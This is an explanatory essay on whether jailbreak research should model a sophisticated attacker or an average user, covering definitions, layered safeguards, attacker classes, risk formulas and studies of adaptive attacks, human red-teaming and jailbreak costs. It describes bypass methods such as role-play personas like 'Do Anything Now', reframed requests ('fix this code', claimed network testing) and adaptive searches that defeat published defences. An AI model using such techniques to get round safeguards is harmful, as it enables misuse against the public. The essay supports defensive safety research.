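# Should Jailbreak Research Assume a Sophisticated Attacker or an Average User?

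## What is a jailbreak, and what must a threat model state?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model so that it does something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon or malicious software, and add further safeguards around them. Jailbreak researchers look for ways past these safeguards, measure how well the safeguards work and build defences. Universities, AI companies and government bodies all do this research, and they all have to make assumptions about who is attempting the jailbreak. Some assume a skilled attacker who will spend weeks on the problem, while others assume anyone who can type a request, and this choice can determine whether a safeguard looks strong or weak.

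Published definitions of a jailbreak agree that it gets around a model's restrictions. In a July 2026 post on rating the severity of jailbreaks, Anthropic described them as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) adds that the attacker must be the system's primary user and must intend to get around restrictions on its output.

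### Wrong answers and hidden instructions

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, formally distinguishes jailbreaks from other harmful answers. In a jailbreak, the attacker takes a harmful request P that the model would normally refuse, applies a transformation T, and submits T(P) instead. The jailbreak succeeds if the model's response fulfils the intent of P. The judge assesses the response against P rather than T(P), because the transformation may have disguised what the attacker wanted. If the model answers P as typed, there was no jailbreak, and the safeguards failed for everybody.

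*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), a draft benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, scores these two failures separately. It tests a model on plain harmful prompts, some in the voice of a naive user and some in that of a knowledgeable one, and then on the same prompts under widely known jailbreak techniques. The resilience gap is the drop in the share of safe responses. It should be read alongside the share of safe responses to plain prompts. If one model responds safely to 95% of plain prompts and 75% of attacked ones, and another to 60% and 55%, the second has the smaller gap (5 points rather than 20) but responds safely less often to both kinds of prompt.

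The formal definition puts no limit on T. A person who rewords a refused question once and gets an answer has carried out a jailbreak, and so has a team that searched for months. (NIST's definition would exclude someone who reworded the question innocently, since it requires intent.) Easy transformations can work in practice. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline, warned that models with refusal training often complied once an adversary reframed the request or added text to it. So the word "jailbreak" alone doesn't indicate how much skill or effort the bypass took.

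Prompt injection is a related attack. In its most discussed form, the attacker hides instructions in material the assistant reads, such as an email the user asks it to summarise, and the assistant follows them. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), another survey, lists emails, PDFs and web pages as carriers. NIST points out that the attacker here is a third party and the user is often the victim. The attack works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel.

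Researchers disagree about how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. Goel and colleagues follow a draft international standard and treat jailbreaking as a special case of prompt injection in which the user supplies the offending input. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats them as separate steps of one attack, in which injection gets the attacker's instructions into the model's input and jailbreaking then removes the model's constraints. An injected text can contain a jailbreak, so the categories overlap in practice. The choice between a sophisticated attacker and an average user mostly concerns the person who enters the prompt, and many defence papers consider only that person. *DoubtProbe* (2026), for example, considers only prompts that the user submits directly and leaves out injection through documents, tools or agents.

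### The safeguards a request passes through

A commercial AI product usually has several safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer with a fairly full set. A user must pass an identity check to open an account. An input classifier, which is a separate AI model, screens every message for harmful requests. The assistant has had refusal training, so it may decline on its own. If it answers, an output classifier examines the request and the answer together and can block the answer. A user who keeps making suspicious requests faces a suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in egregious cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. The developer also pays for reports of new jailbreaks and retrains the model and classifiers on them every 24 hours.

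The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards by purpose. Access safeguards keep threat actors out of the system, system safeguards prevent people who already have access from eliciting harmful behaviour, and maintenance safeguards keep the other safeguards effective as new attacks appear.

Real deployments resemble the hypothetical one. Anthropic says it protects Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, with classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably benign, a band the company calls a safety margin. The margin increases over-refusal, the blocking of legitimate requests, but it also means that some jailbreaks only get responses to requests within the margin and unlock nothing dangerous.

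An attack that defeats refusal training has therefore not yet defeated the product's other safeguards. But anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and a person who runs it on their own hardware faces no account ban. NIST also notes that an attacker who controls a model's parameters can remove the refusal behaviour by further training.

### The parts of a threat model

Which of these safeguards matter, and how much, depends on the attacker, whom a threat model specifies. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, require a threat model to define the goals and constraints of attackers and defenders, the environment, the actions open to each side and the order in which they act. NIST classifies attackers by their objectives, capabilities and knowledge. This classification omits what happens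 after the model has answered, which matters for misuse. In its draft guideline on misuse, NIST therefore asks developers for a "threat profile" that also covers the chain of tasks leading to harm, how far the model helps with each task, and the harm itself.

Together, these sources suggest that a threat model has five parts: the attacker's goal, their knowledge, their access, their attack budget (the attempts, time, money or computation they can spend) and the harm that counts. The illustrative entries below apply these parts to a request for working ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Anthropic lists ransomware among the uses that Fable 5's classifiers should always block.

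| Part | Sophisticated attacker | Average user |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Working ransomware, and a technique that will serve for later requests | Working ransomware, this once |
| Knowledge | Published attack research; how the classifiers have reacted to earlier attempts | How to use a chat window; perhaps a prompt from a forum |
| Access | Several accounts, the programming interface, open-weight models to practise on | One ordinary account |
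| Attack budget | Weeks of work, thousands of automated attempts, money for computation | A handful of attempts in an evening |
| Harm that counts | Help with every step of a serious attack, even if very few people obtain it | Isolated pieces of help, added up over a very large number of people |

Neither column shows whether the person knows anything about malware. Anthropic's severity framework scores this domain skill separately from bypass skill because a jailbreak can require a lot of one and little of the other.

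Actual threat models also combine traits from both columns. The "novice" in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues has little or no experience in the harmful domain and less than $30,000, which sounds like the average user. But their analysis only counts a misuse attempt if the novice spends more than two weeks on it, which is far more persistence than the right-hand column describes. A developer can also consider more than one attacker. NIST's draft gives the example of automated vulnerability discovery, which needs two threat profiles because a criminal organisation and a nation state might use it differently.

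### How testers attack a model and count the results

Testing against a threat model usually means red teaming, in which people or automated systems play the attacker in a structured search for flaws. According to a June 2026 statement by Anthropic, its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. But a red team only approximates the attacker in the threat model. NIST warns in its draft that an organisation may be unable to reproduce a malicious actor's time, resources or niche expertise, and that realistic imitation can itself be dangerous or unethical.

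Jailbreak studies most often report an attack success rate, which testers can calculate per request or per attempt. Suppose they try 100 harmful requests ten times each, and for 50 of the requests exactly one attempt works. The rate is 50% if they count requests and 5% if they count attempts. The 50% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, while someone who tries only once has a chance of success closer to 5%. The rate also depends on who or what judges the answers. Boreiko and colleagues note that no judge can detect every jailbreak perfectly, and that such a judge would solve the whole problem because a developer could use it to block them all.

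A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Clymer and colleagues also require that the technique be automatic or trivial to carry out, and that the answers match what a model without safeguards would give. Anthropic contrasts universal jailbreaks with narrow ones, which unlock one specific behaviour. It reported on 30 June 2026 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. *The Promptware Kill Chain* instead uses "universal" for attacks that carry over from one model to another, which NIST calls transferability.

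Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of it, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its internals and can only send inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box attacks cover the range in between. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical and says the main reason for white-box attacks is to study worst cases. These categories can overlap, because an attacker can develop a technique on an open-weight model, with full access, and then try it on a closed one.

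An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or adjusts against the particular defence under test. Boreiko and colleagues ran attacks on ten small open-weight models, with and without a filter that rejects any prompt containing a sufficiently improbable sequence of words. They set the filter's threshold so that 99.9% of ordinary text passes. The strongest attack, which combines a fixed template with random search, succeeded on 89% of requests on average without the filter. The filter stopped almost all prompts from the original version of this attack, but when the researchers rebuilt it to choose only word pairs the filter would accept, the success rate rose back to 82%. Testing only the original attack would therefore have greatly overstated the filter's strength. The models were older and lacked the classifiers and account monitoring of a commercial product, so the percentages should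 not be applied to current systems.

### Two lines of work

The experiment with the filter belongs to a line of research that began with image classifiers, programs that assign labels to pictures. Researchers found that an algorithm could compute changes to a picture that were too small for a person to notice but made the classifier give the wrong label. Their usual threat model was a single inequality, ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ r, which requires the altered image x′ to stay within a fixed distance r of the original x. Boreiko and colleagues credit this shared rule with much of the field's progress. Researchers then applied the search methods to text classifiers and later to chatbots, where an algorithm looks for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a request it would otherwise refuse. The 2023 paper *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*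 showed that such strings could work across many requests and several models. Language has no agreed equivalent of the distance r, which is one reason critics find many threat models in this line of research unrealistic. The attacks were still a concern in June 2026, when the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had ever successfully addressed them and pointed to its work on classifiers as relevant.

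The other line started with users. From late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, people wrote jailbreak prompts by hand and shared them online, with no algorithm and no access to the model's internals. Many relied on role-play, and NIST's taxonomy still lists the persona "Do Anything Now" as an example. The taxonomy groups manual methods by the weakness they exploit. Some exploit a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its safety training, while others use a kind of input that the safety training never covered but the model can still interpret. The threat model in *DecipherGuard* (2025) still has attackers collecting prompts from open repositories and community forums, but this line now also includes automated attacks. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) separates attacks that search over individual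 tokens, the fragments of text a model processes, from attacks that work at the level of meaning. Its examples of the latter include prompts that language-model agents propose, test and refine against the target. A readable jailbreak prompt may therefore come from a forum user or from an automated search with a large budget.

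## What separates a sophisticated attacker from an average user?

The word "sophisticated" can refer to at least six attributes of an attacker. Bypass skill is the ability to get past a model's safeguards, while domain skill is competence in the harmful task itself, such as growing a pathogen or breaking into a network. Persistence is how long or how many times a person will try before giving up. Money can buy computation, extra accounts and other people's expertise. Access ranges from one ordinary chat account to the parameters of an open-weight model. Intent is what the person wants to do with the answer. Unlike the other five, it isn't a resource, and people at any level of skill can be malicious or harmless.

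Researchers often set several of these attributes at once when they describe an attacker, which makes it harder to tell whom a test result applies to.

### The users in MLCommons' benchmarks

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) defines three users: a typical adult, an adult with malicious intent, and an adult at risk of suicide or self-harm. The malicious adult and the at-risk adult both behave in a "technically non-sophisticated way". They know little about how to cause the harm, so they ask basic questions, and little about AI models, so they don't attempt jailbreaks. Someone who lacks only one of these kinds of knowledge doesn't fit the definition, and Vidgen and colleagues left sophisticated malicious and vulnerable users to future work. To be able to publish their roughly 43,000 prompts, they also left out specialist terms,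 which made the prompts less like a domain expert's questions.

*AILuminate* (2025) describes the next version, which has two users instead. The naive user asks directly for the hazardous answer. The knowledgeable user has a basic understanding of AI safety and might add a misleading reason for asking. Either may be malicious or vulnerable. "Knowledgeable" refers only to skill at bypassing safeguards, so a professional chemist who asked a plain question would count as naive. The benchmark sends one prompt and grades one response, which leaves almost no room for persistence. Neither user is an expert who adjusts each prompt based on the last answer, and *AILuminate* warns that such a person "would achieve a substantially higher unsafe rate". A good grade is therefore evidence about how a model responds to people who ask once and with little skill.

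*MSTS* (2025), a related test suite for models that accept images, makes the same choice more openly. It assumes two kinds of user, "unsophisticated vulnerable" and "unsophisticated malicious", so its prompts are simple and explicit.

Testers who try to simulate average users can also end up simulating red teamers by accident. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) presents a tool in which a language model invents characters and varies test prompts to suit them. The tool was meant to produce both professional red teamers and everyday users, but language models tended to produce characters resembling red teamers even when told not to, so the instructions had to stress the everyday framing throughout.

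### People who jailbreak for sport or work

Interviews with jailbreakers suggest that skill at jailbreaking has little to do with formal training. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. They began with the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaks and asked them to suggest others. Several interviewees were research scientists or software engineers, but others included an artist, a game designer, a student and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. The interviewees' education ranged from high school to doctorates.

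Most attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Many were also worried about what the models might do and wanted the public to see how easily the models broke, and a few were paid for the work or hoped to be. Apart from the professionals, most estimated that a single attack took between 15 minutes and an afternoon. They worked largely by intuition and borrowed freely from one another on Twitter, Reddit and chat servers. One professional red team started with methods from academic research, then abandoned them for those of hobbyists on Twitter.

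The interviewees said a prompt that worked one week could fail the next because developers kept updating the models. Much of their skill therefore lay in finding replacements, which someone who has only copied a prompt may be unable to do. Many of the techniques they demonstrated had stopped working on popular models by the time the study appeared, so its time estimates are also out of date.

All 28 interviewees said they meant no harm. Inie and colleagues point out that nobody was likely to confess to a crime in an interview, and that they had approached only people who shared their jailbreaks openly. The study is good evidence that someone can be highly skilled at jailbreaking without malicious intent, but it can't be used to estimate how many skilled people are malicious.

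Less skilled people can also succeed. Inie and colleagues cite a user study with 92 participants in which people with no computing background jailbroke models, although participants who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to do better. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a safety test retired in January 2025, used 1,000 prompts written by ten full-time red teamers, whose backgrounds included rhetorical theory, special education, photography and chemistry. Scale AI chose them partly for their creativity, after three rounds of interviews that included live jailbreaking.

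Ordinary users also commonly attempt jailbreaks. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least weekly in mid-2024. About 28% of them, or about two thirds of those who had met a refusal, had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had refused to give. They gave entertainment, testing the limits and wanting the information as reasons about equally often.

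The survey uses a broad notion of jailbreaking. It covers both successful and failed attempts, and it includes a respondent whose chatbot wouldn't describe a gory scene for a book. The answers are also self-reported. Even so, the survey makes it hard to treat an attempted jailbreak as a sign of sophistication or malice.

### How far money can replace skill

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), researchers at the research nonprofit FAR.AI split known jailbreaks into building blocks, wrote a toolkit that recombines them automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. They then estimated how much an attacker with this toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

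Finding a jailbreak that worked in every tested domain cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found no such universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If one exists, they estimate that finding it this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

These prices assume a low-effort attacker, so the toolkit and the money partly replace bypass skill. For some models, though, an expert attacker could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. An ordinary user doesn't have FAR.AI's toolkit, although some of its building blocks came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about fifteen minutes.

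The results also mean that how sophisticated an attacker needs to be depends partly on the target model. Somebody with $100 and the toolkit could afford the search that broke Grok 4.5 but would probably fail to break Fable 5.

### From the accidental user to the state

The table below groups the people in these sources, and some who don't appear in them, into seven classes. The entries describe typical members, and individuals will differ.

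| Class | Intent | Bypass skill | Domain skill | Persistence, money and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental user | None; strays into a sensitive topic | None | Usually little | One account and no special effort |
| Vulnerable user | May want to hurt themselves | Little | Little | One account, perhaps over many conversations |
| Curious user | Fun, or testing the limits | Anything from none to very high | Usually little | Minutes to an afternoon |
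| Low-skill criminal | Fraud or harassment | Little, or copied from others | Little | Many cheap attempts |
| Determined individual | Serious harm to others | Whatever practice brings | Varies widely | Weeks of work and personal savings |
| Expert team | Organised crime, or paid testing | High | High, or hired | Months, a budget and many accounts |
| State | Espionage, sabotage or war | High | High | Very large resources, including its own models |

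Some researchers use a single scale instead. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) sorts people who misuse AI for cyberattacks into five tiers, from low-skill attackers who work in high volume up to operators at the level of a nation state. It adapts the tiers from a scale by the research organisation RAND, which describes people who would break into AI companies to steal their models. A single scale is reasonable for cyberattacks if attackers with more skill also tend to have more money and access. It works badly for a gifted hobbyist, who would be near the top for bypass skill and at the bottom for intent. Vulnerable users don't fit on it either, because the person using the AI is also the person at risk.

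Inie and colleagues offer two distinctions that handle these cases better. They ask whether the person meant to produce harmful content, and whether that person or somebody else receives it. A phone scam is intentional and aimed at others. One interviewee described the opposite case, in which a counselling chatbot suggested suicide after the interviewee told it about fairly ordinary problems. Nobody was attacking the chatbot, so making its safeguards harder to bypass wouldn't have prevented the suggestion.

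The classes are also hard to tell apart from their prompts. Scale AI says the plain requests in its test could come from people with bad intentions and no tactics, or from people who raised a sensitive subject by mistake. Vidgen and colleagues concede that true intent can't always be inferred from a prompt, and that few people are only malicious or only vulnerable.

### Three people who are hard to classify

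A trained biologist who has never jailbroken anything is an average user, if that means someone with no special bypass skill. She would be in the naive group of MLCommons' benchmark if she asked her questions plainly. But she could be dangerous with only a modest amount of help, because she could recognise a wrong answer, fill in a missing step and carry out the work. She may also need fewer jailbreaks than a novice, because many of the things she wants to know are ordinary laboratory questions that a model has good reason to answer.

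A teenager who is very good at jailbreaks but knows no chemistry has the reverse profile. He can probably get a model to answer a forbidden question about a chemical weapon, but he can't tell whether the answer is right and has no means of acting on it. A red team would rightly count his success as a serious failure of the safeguards, since the answer might have gone to someone else. The harm he is likely to cause is still small. Anthropic's separate scores for the two skills can capture a case like his.

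A novice with a copied prompt can do what the teenager can, without having the teenager's bypass skill, until the developer blocks the prompt. After that, the novice can only make plain requests. The attacked prompts in the benchmark by Goel and colleagues come close to simulating this person. Whether the novice counts as sophisticated depends on whether the threat model describes what the attacker knows or what the attacker can do.

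### Risk as a sum over classes of attacker

It is easier to compare such people if risk is a sum over classes of attacker:

R = Σᵢ (Nᵢ × bᵢ × cᵢ × Hᵢ)

For each class i, N is the number of people who seek harmful help from the model, b is each person's chance of getting past the safeguards, c is the chance that someone who gets past them turns the output into harm, and H is the size of that harm. Bypass skill, persistence, money and access mainly affect b. Domain skill mainly affects c, while intent affects N and H. The biologist has a low b and a high c, and the teenager has a high b and a very low c. For accidental and vulnerable users, b is the chance that the model gives a harmful answer.

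As an invented example, suppose 100,000 low-skill fraudsters try to misuse a model. If 20% get past its safeguards, 1% of those succeed in a fraud, and each fraud costs $5,000, the expected loss is $1 million. Suppose ten expert teams also try. If 80% get past the safeguards, 5% of those succeed, and each success costs $2.5 million, the teams add another $1 million in expected loss. A new safeguard that stops 90% of the fraudsters who used to get through, but none of the teams, would cut the total from $2 million to $1.1 million. But if each success by a team cost $250 million, the teams would account for $100 million of the expected loss, and the same safeguard would reduce the total by less than 1%.

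Persistence can greatly raise the chance of a successful jailbreak. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 1%, a person who tries 100 times has a 63% chance, and one who tries 500 times is almost certain to succeed. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures, which raises their chances, and developers ban accounts, which lowers them.

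The sum also overstates the model's contribution if c includes harm that people would have caused anyway. A state laboratory might be very likely to succeed with a model's help and almost as likely to succeed without it. Clymer and colleagues deal with this by asking experts for two curves, which give the chance of synthesising a dangerous pathogen after t hours of work with the AI assistant and without it. Their definitions imply that the added risk is:

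a × D × ∫ f(t) × [p_with(t) − p_without(t)] dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts in a year, D is the expected damage from a success, and f(t) is the distribution of the time attackers invest. This treats persistence as a matter of degree, so nobody has to be labeled casual or determined. It also means that a safeguard can be useful even if every determined attacker eventually beats it, because jailbreaking takes time away from their work on the pathogen.

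*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses a similarly structured sum, but over attack pathways. For each pathway, it multiplies the baseline number of opportunities, the extra volume of attacks that AI makes possible, the chance of success and the harm per success. It then weights each product by how exposed the pathway is when the model is released in a particular way.

People who want research to assume a sophisticated attacker generally think H matters most. They believe a few attackers could do enough damage to outweigh their small number, and that these attackers' b is the hardest to reduce. People who would assume an average user put more weight on N. They expect most of the harm to come from very large numbers of people who ask plainly or try something simple, even if each does comparatively little damage. A sceptic of both positions could argue that c limits harm the most, because most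 people who get a forbidden answer can't do much with it.

Some researchers have worked on estimating the terms, at least for cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with the risk each type of attacker poses with little or no use of AI. Experts then estimate how AI with a given benchmark performance would change each factor, and a simulation combines their answers into a distribution for the total risk. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), current AI raised the estimated risk in seven of nine attack scenarios. None of the four factors (the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack) accounted for most of the increase across scenarios, and AI didn't consistently help either low-level or high-level attackers more.

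Those results are tentative because they rest on expert judgement about the systems of 2025, and because the four factors don't include a separate probability of getting past the safeguards. For cyberattacks, though, the results are evidence against any general claim that either N or H is decisive, and a developer would probably have to estimate the terms separately for each kind of attack.

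## Why assume a sophisticated attacker?

The case for assuming a sophisticated attacker comes mostly from computer security, where engineers usually judge a defence by the best attack anyone can mount against it. It rests on four claims. A defence should hold even when the attacker knows its design. Attackers adapt to the defences they meet. When the potential harm is catastrophic, a single successful attack can be enough to cause it. A system that withstands the strongest attacker also withstands weaker ones. If all four claims are right, researchers can test against the strongest attacker they can find and needn't simulate anyone else.

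### The enemy knows the system

In 1883 the Dutch linguist and cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of rules for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, holds that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". One reason for the rule is that an army can replace a stolen key more easily than a method all its clerks have learned. Making a design public also lets outsiders look for mistakes that otherwise only the enemy might find.

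The principle doesn't transfer neatly to AI safeguards, because most of them, including refusal training, have no short, replaceable secret, or key, that would keep working after an attacker had learned everything else about them. A few defences do rely on something similar. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs an assistant twice, the second time with a hidden dummy request in place of the user's. If the assistant takes the same action both times, MELON treats the action as the result of an injected instruction. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked MELON with and without knowledge of how it works. On one open-weight model, their automated attack succeeded 95% of the time with that knowledge and 76% of the time without it, so secrecy helped somewhat but not enough to save the defence.

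Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works rather than how much computation it takes to break. Many modern ciphers could also be broken with enough computation, but the amount required is far beyond any existing technology. Nasr and colleagues see no comparable protection in a defence that fails after a cluster of graphics processors has run for a day. A developer might reply that very few people would rent a cluster for a day to get past a chatbot's safeguards. That may be true, but we can't use Kerckhoffs's principle to determine who the attackers are.

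### Attackers adapt

A developer has to release a safeguard before anyone can attack it, so the attacker always gets to respond. Tests that reuse old jailbreak prompts leave this response out. Nasr and colleagues complain that such tests are now common for language models, even though researchers on image classifiers learned years ago that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke published defences.

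Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration for chatbots in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. They tested four defences, all built on a small open-weight model, using 240 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. Up to three experienced human testers worked on each request through an ordinary chat interface, each tester spending at most 30 minutes on it. Most had already helped test at least three leading language models before release.

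Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks on three of the defences and counted a request as broken if any of the six succeeded. The automated attacks broke 8%, 10% and 68% of the requests, while the human testers broke 52%, 75% and 88%. The fourth defence was a closed product called CYGNET, and automated attacks had a 0% success rate in its creators' tests. The human testers broke 70% of the requests, although the two CYGNET figures aren't directly comparable because the set-ups differed. The human testers' successful attacks took between 13 and 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

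The gap does not measure human ingenuity alone. The automated attacks had to succeed in one message, while the human testers could hold a conversation, and about 92% of the testers' successes took more than one turn. Li and colleagues also say that human testing cost orders of magnitude more, so a comparison at equal cost might look different. But two of the automated attacks had full access to the model's internals, which the human testers lacked. The automated tests evidently missed a kind of attack that anyone with some practice could carry out through a chat window.

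Skill at bypassing safeguards was less useful when the request was highly technical. In a separate experiment, the testers attacked a model from which Li and colleagues had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge. They spent 240 hours on 43 questions and again did better than the automated attacks, but they succeeded less often than on the general benchmark. None of the testers had technical experience in biosecurity, and Li and colleagues suspect that an attacker would need some. A red team that is skilled at jailbreaking can therefore still underestimate what a trained biologist could extract.

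One defence in the 2024 study used circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful. The combined automated attacks succeeded on only 8% of requests against it. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues adapted an automated attack to a circuit-breaker defence, tested it on requests from the same benchmark, and succeeded 100% of the time. The experiments differed in their details, but the contrast suggests that the early automated attacks were weak and that the defence had never been strong.

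### Twelve defences and a contest

Nasr and colleagues tested circuit breakers and eleven other defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero according to their creators. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work and tuned it. Their automated attacks propose an input, score the result and use the score to improve the next input. The table gives the success rates, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model for the separate detectors.

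| Approach | Defence | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Protective instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | About 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI Detector | 90% |
| | PromptGuard | 94% |
| | Model Armor | 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
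| A test hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 95% |

MetaSecAlign shows how much the choice of attacker can matter. Its creators reported that a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time. The adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time in the same kind of test environment.

Nasr and colleagues tested only two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks, and the rest against prompt injections. They treat the two as one problem, and the two do have a lot in common technically, but only the RPO and Circuit Breakers results are direct evidence about jailbreak defences.

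The success rate also depended on the underlying model. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the automated search succeeded 47% to 81% of the time, depending on which added defence was in place. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise these rates, but they didn't test this.

They also tested most of the defences in isolation, whereas commercial products combine several. An Anthropic spokesperson said of Claude's safeguards that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others", in a New York Times report that The Indian Express republished in May 2026. Nasr and colleagues say their attacks still worked when they combined detectors, but they did not face a company that could ban their accounts. Bans would have to come quickly to make much difference, because in the scenarios that the search eventually beat, the median number of attempts before the first success ranged from 13 to 110.

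Nasr and colleagues also organised a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, who tried to plant instructions in material that an AI agent would read. The participants defeated all 40 challenges. They and the automated search both attempted 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of these, and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The best individual among those who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

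The collective score counts a scenario as broken if any participant broke it. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the automated search had a single run of at most 800 attempts. The search also did better than the other two people who attempted all 29 scenarios. So the contest shows that a crowd containing some experts can find weaknesses that a good automated attack misses, but it is much weaker evidence that a typical expert would outperform the automated attack.

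### One success may be enough

Why should a researcher care about the best attack rather than the typical one? The two measures can be written as:

average failure = E[h(x)], for x drawn from a distribution D of prompts

worst-case failure = max h(x), over all prompts x in a set A

Here h(x) is 1 if the model gives harmful help in response to prompt x and 0 otherwise, D is the distribution of prompts people typically send, and A is the set of prompts the attacker can send. A model that fails on one prompt in a million has a very low average failure rate, but its worst-case failure is 1.

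In the contest, for example, only 0.4% of submissions, or about one in 250, succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with the Spotlighting defence and a low reasoning setting. A tester who sampled a few dozen submissions might well have concluded that the system was secure. But if attempts were independent, a person who made 500 would have an 87% chance of at least one success.

Benchmark averages can also mislead. Li and colleagues point out that their testers had to jailbreak the model on 240 varied requests under a time limit, while a malicious person generally wants help with only a few and can spend longer or recruit others. An attacker can get the one answer that matters to them even if the success rate across the benchmark is low.

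How much a single successful jailbreak matters depends on the kind of harm. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, notes that harm depends on the domain and the adversary. Abusive messages do damage roughly in proportion to their number, so the average is a reasonable measure of a model that sometimes writes them. A single success matters more with instructions for a weapon, because someone who has obtained them can keep using them and pass them on even after developers block the jailbreak.

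Even for a weapon, "one success" is a slight exaggeration. A person who wants to make a pathogen probably needs correct answers to many questions, and then has to do the laboratory work. A jailbreak that works once, on one question, may contribute very little. The premise is more convincing when the one success is finding a universal jailbreak, which would help the attacker with every step.

The 2019 guide also suggests that worst cases would be worth studying even if no attackers existed, because resistance to attack is a separate measure of progress in machine learning. Image classifiers that outperformed people on ordinary pictures could drop to the level of random guessing when an adversary altered the pictures slightly. Their accuracy on ordinary pictures had concealed a large difference between how machines and people make decisions.

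### Does a strong defence also stop weak attackers?

The claim that it does is true by definition in one sense. Suppose everything an average user can send is also available to the expert, so that the user's set of prompts is contained in the expert's. Then:

max h(x) over the user's prompts ≤ max h(x) over the expert's prompts

If no prompt available to a sophisticated attacker works, no prompt available to an average user will either, but testers can't confirm this because they can't try every prompt on a language model. Red teams test only a sample, and they may concentrate on elaborate prompts because those seem more likely to succeed. They could then miss a plain request that works.

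Some evidence suggests this happens. One tester surveyed by Li and colleagues reported that direct requests worked "extremely well" on CYGNET, the defence against which automated attacks had a reported success rate of 0%. This is one person's impression, and other testers found CYGNET hard to break. A tester also described direct requests as pretty much unusable on the circuit-breaker defence. Still, the testers recorded direct requests among the tactics that worked on all four defences.

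Willison recounts a more recent example from a commercial system. In June 2026, researchers gave Claude Fable 5 code with known or deliberately planted vulnerabilities. The model refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code", and the researchers then turned the results into test scripts by hand. It is debatable whether this was a jailbreak, since fixing bugs is a normal use of a coding model. But the request was very simple, and experts had spent thousands of hours attacking the model before launch.

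The security company LayerX reported something similar about Claude in spring 2026. According to the New York Times, a user could get the model to attack a network by claiming, in a few straightforward sentences, to be testing the network's defences. The newspaper notes that closing this loophole might also stop companies from testing their own networks. Some plain requests may therefore succeed because of where the developer has drawn the line between permitted and forbidden uses. An expert red team that looks only for clever ways across that line will not discover that it is in the wrong place.

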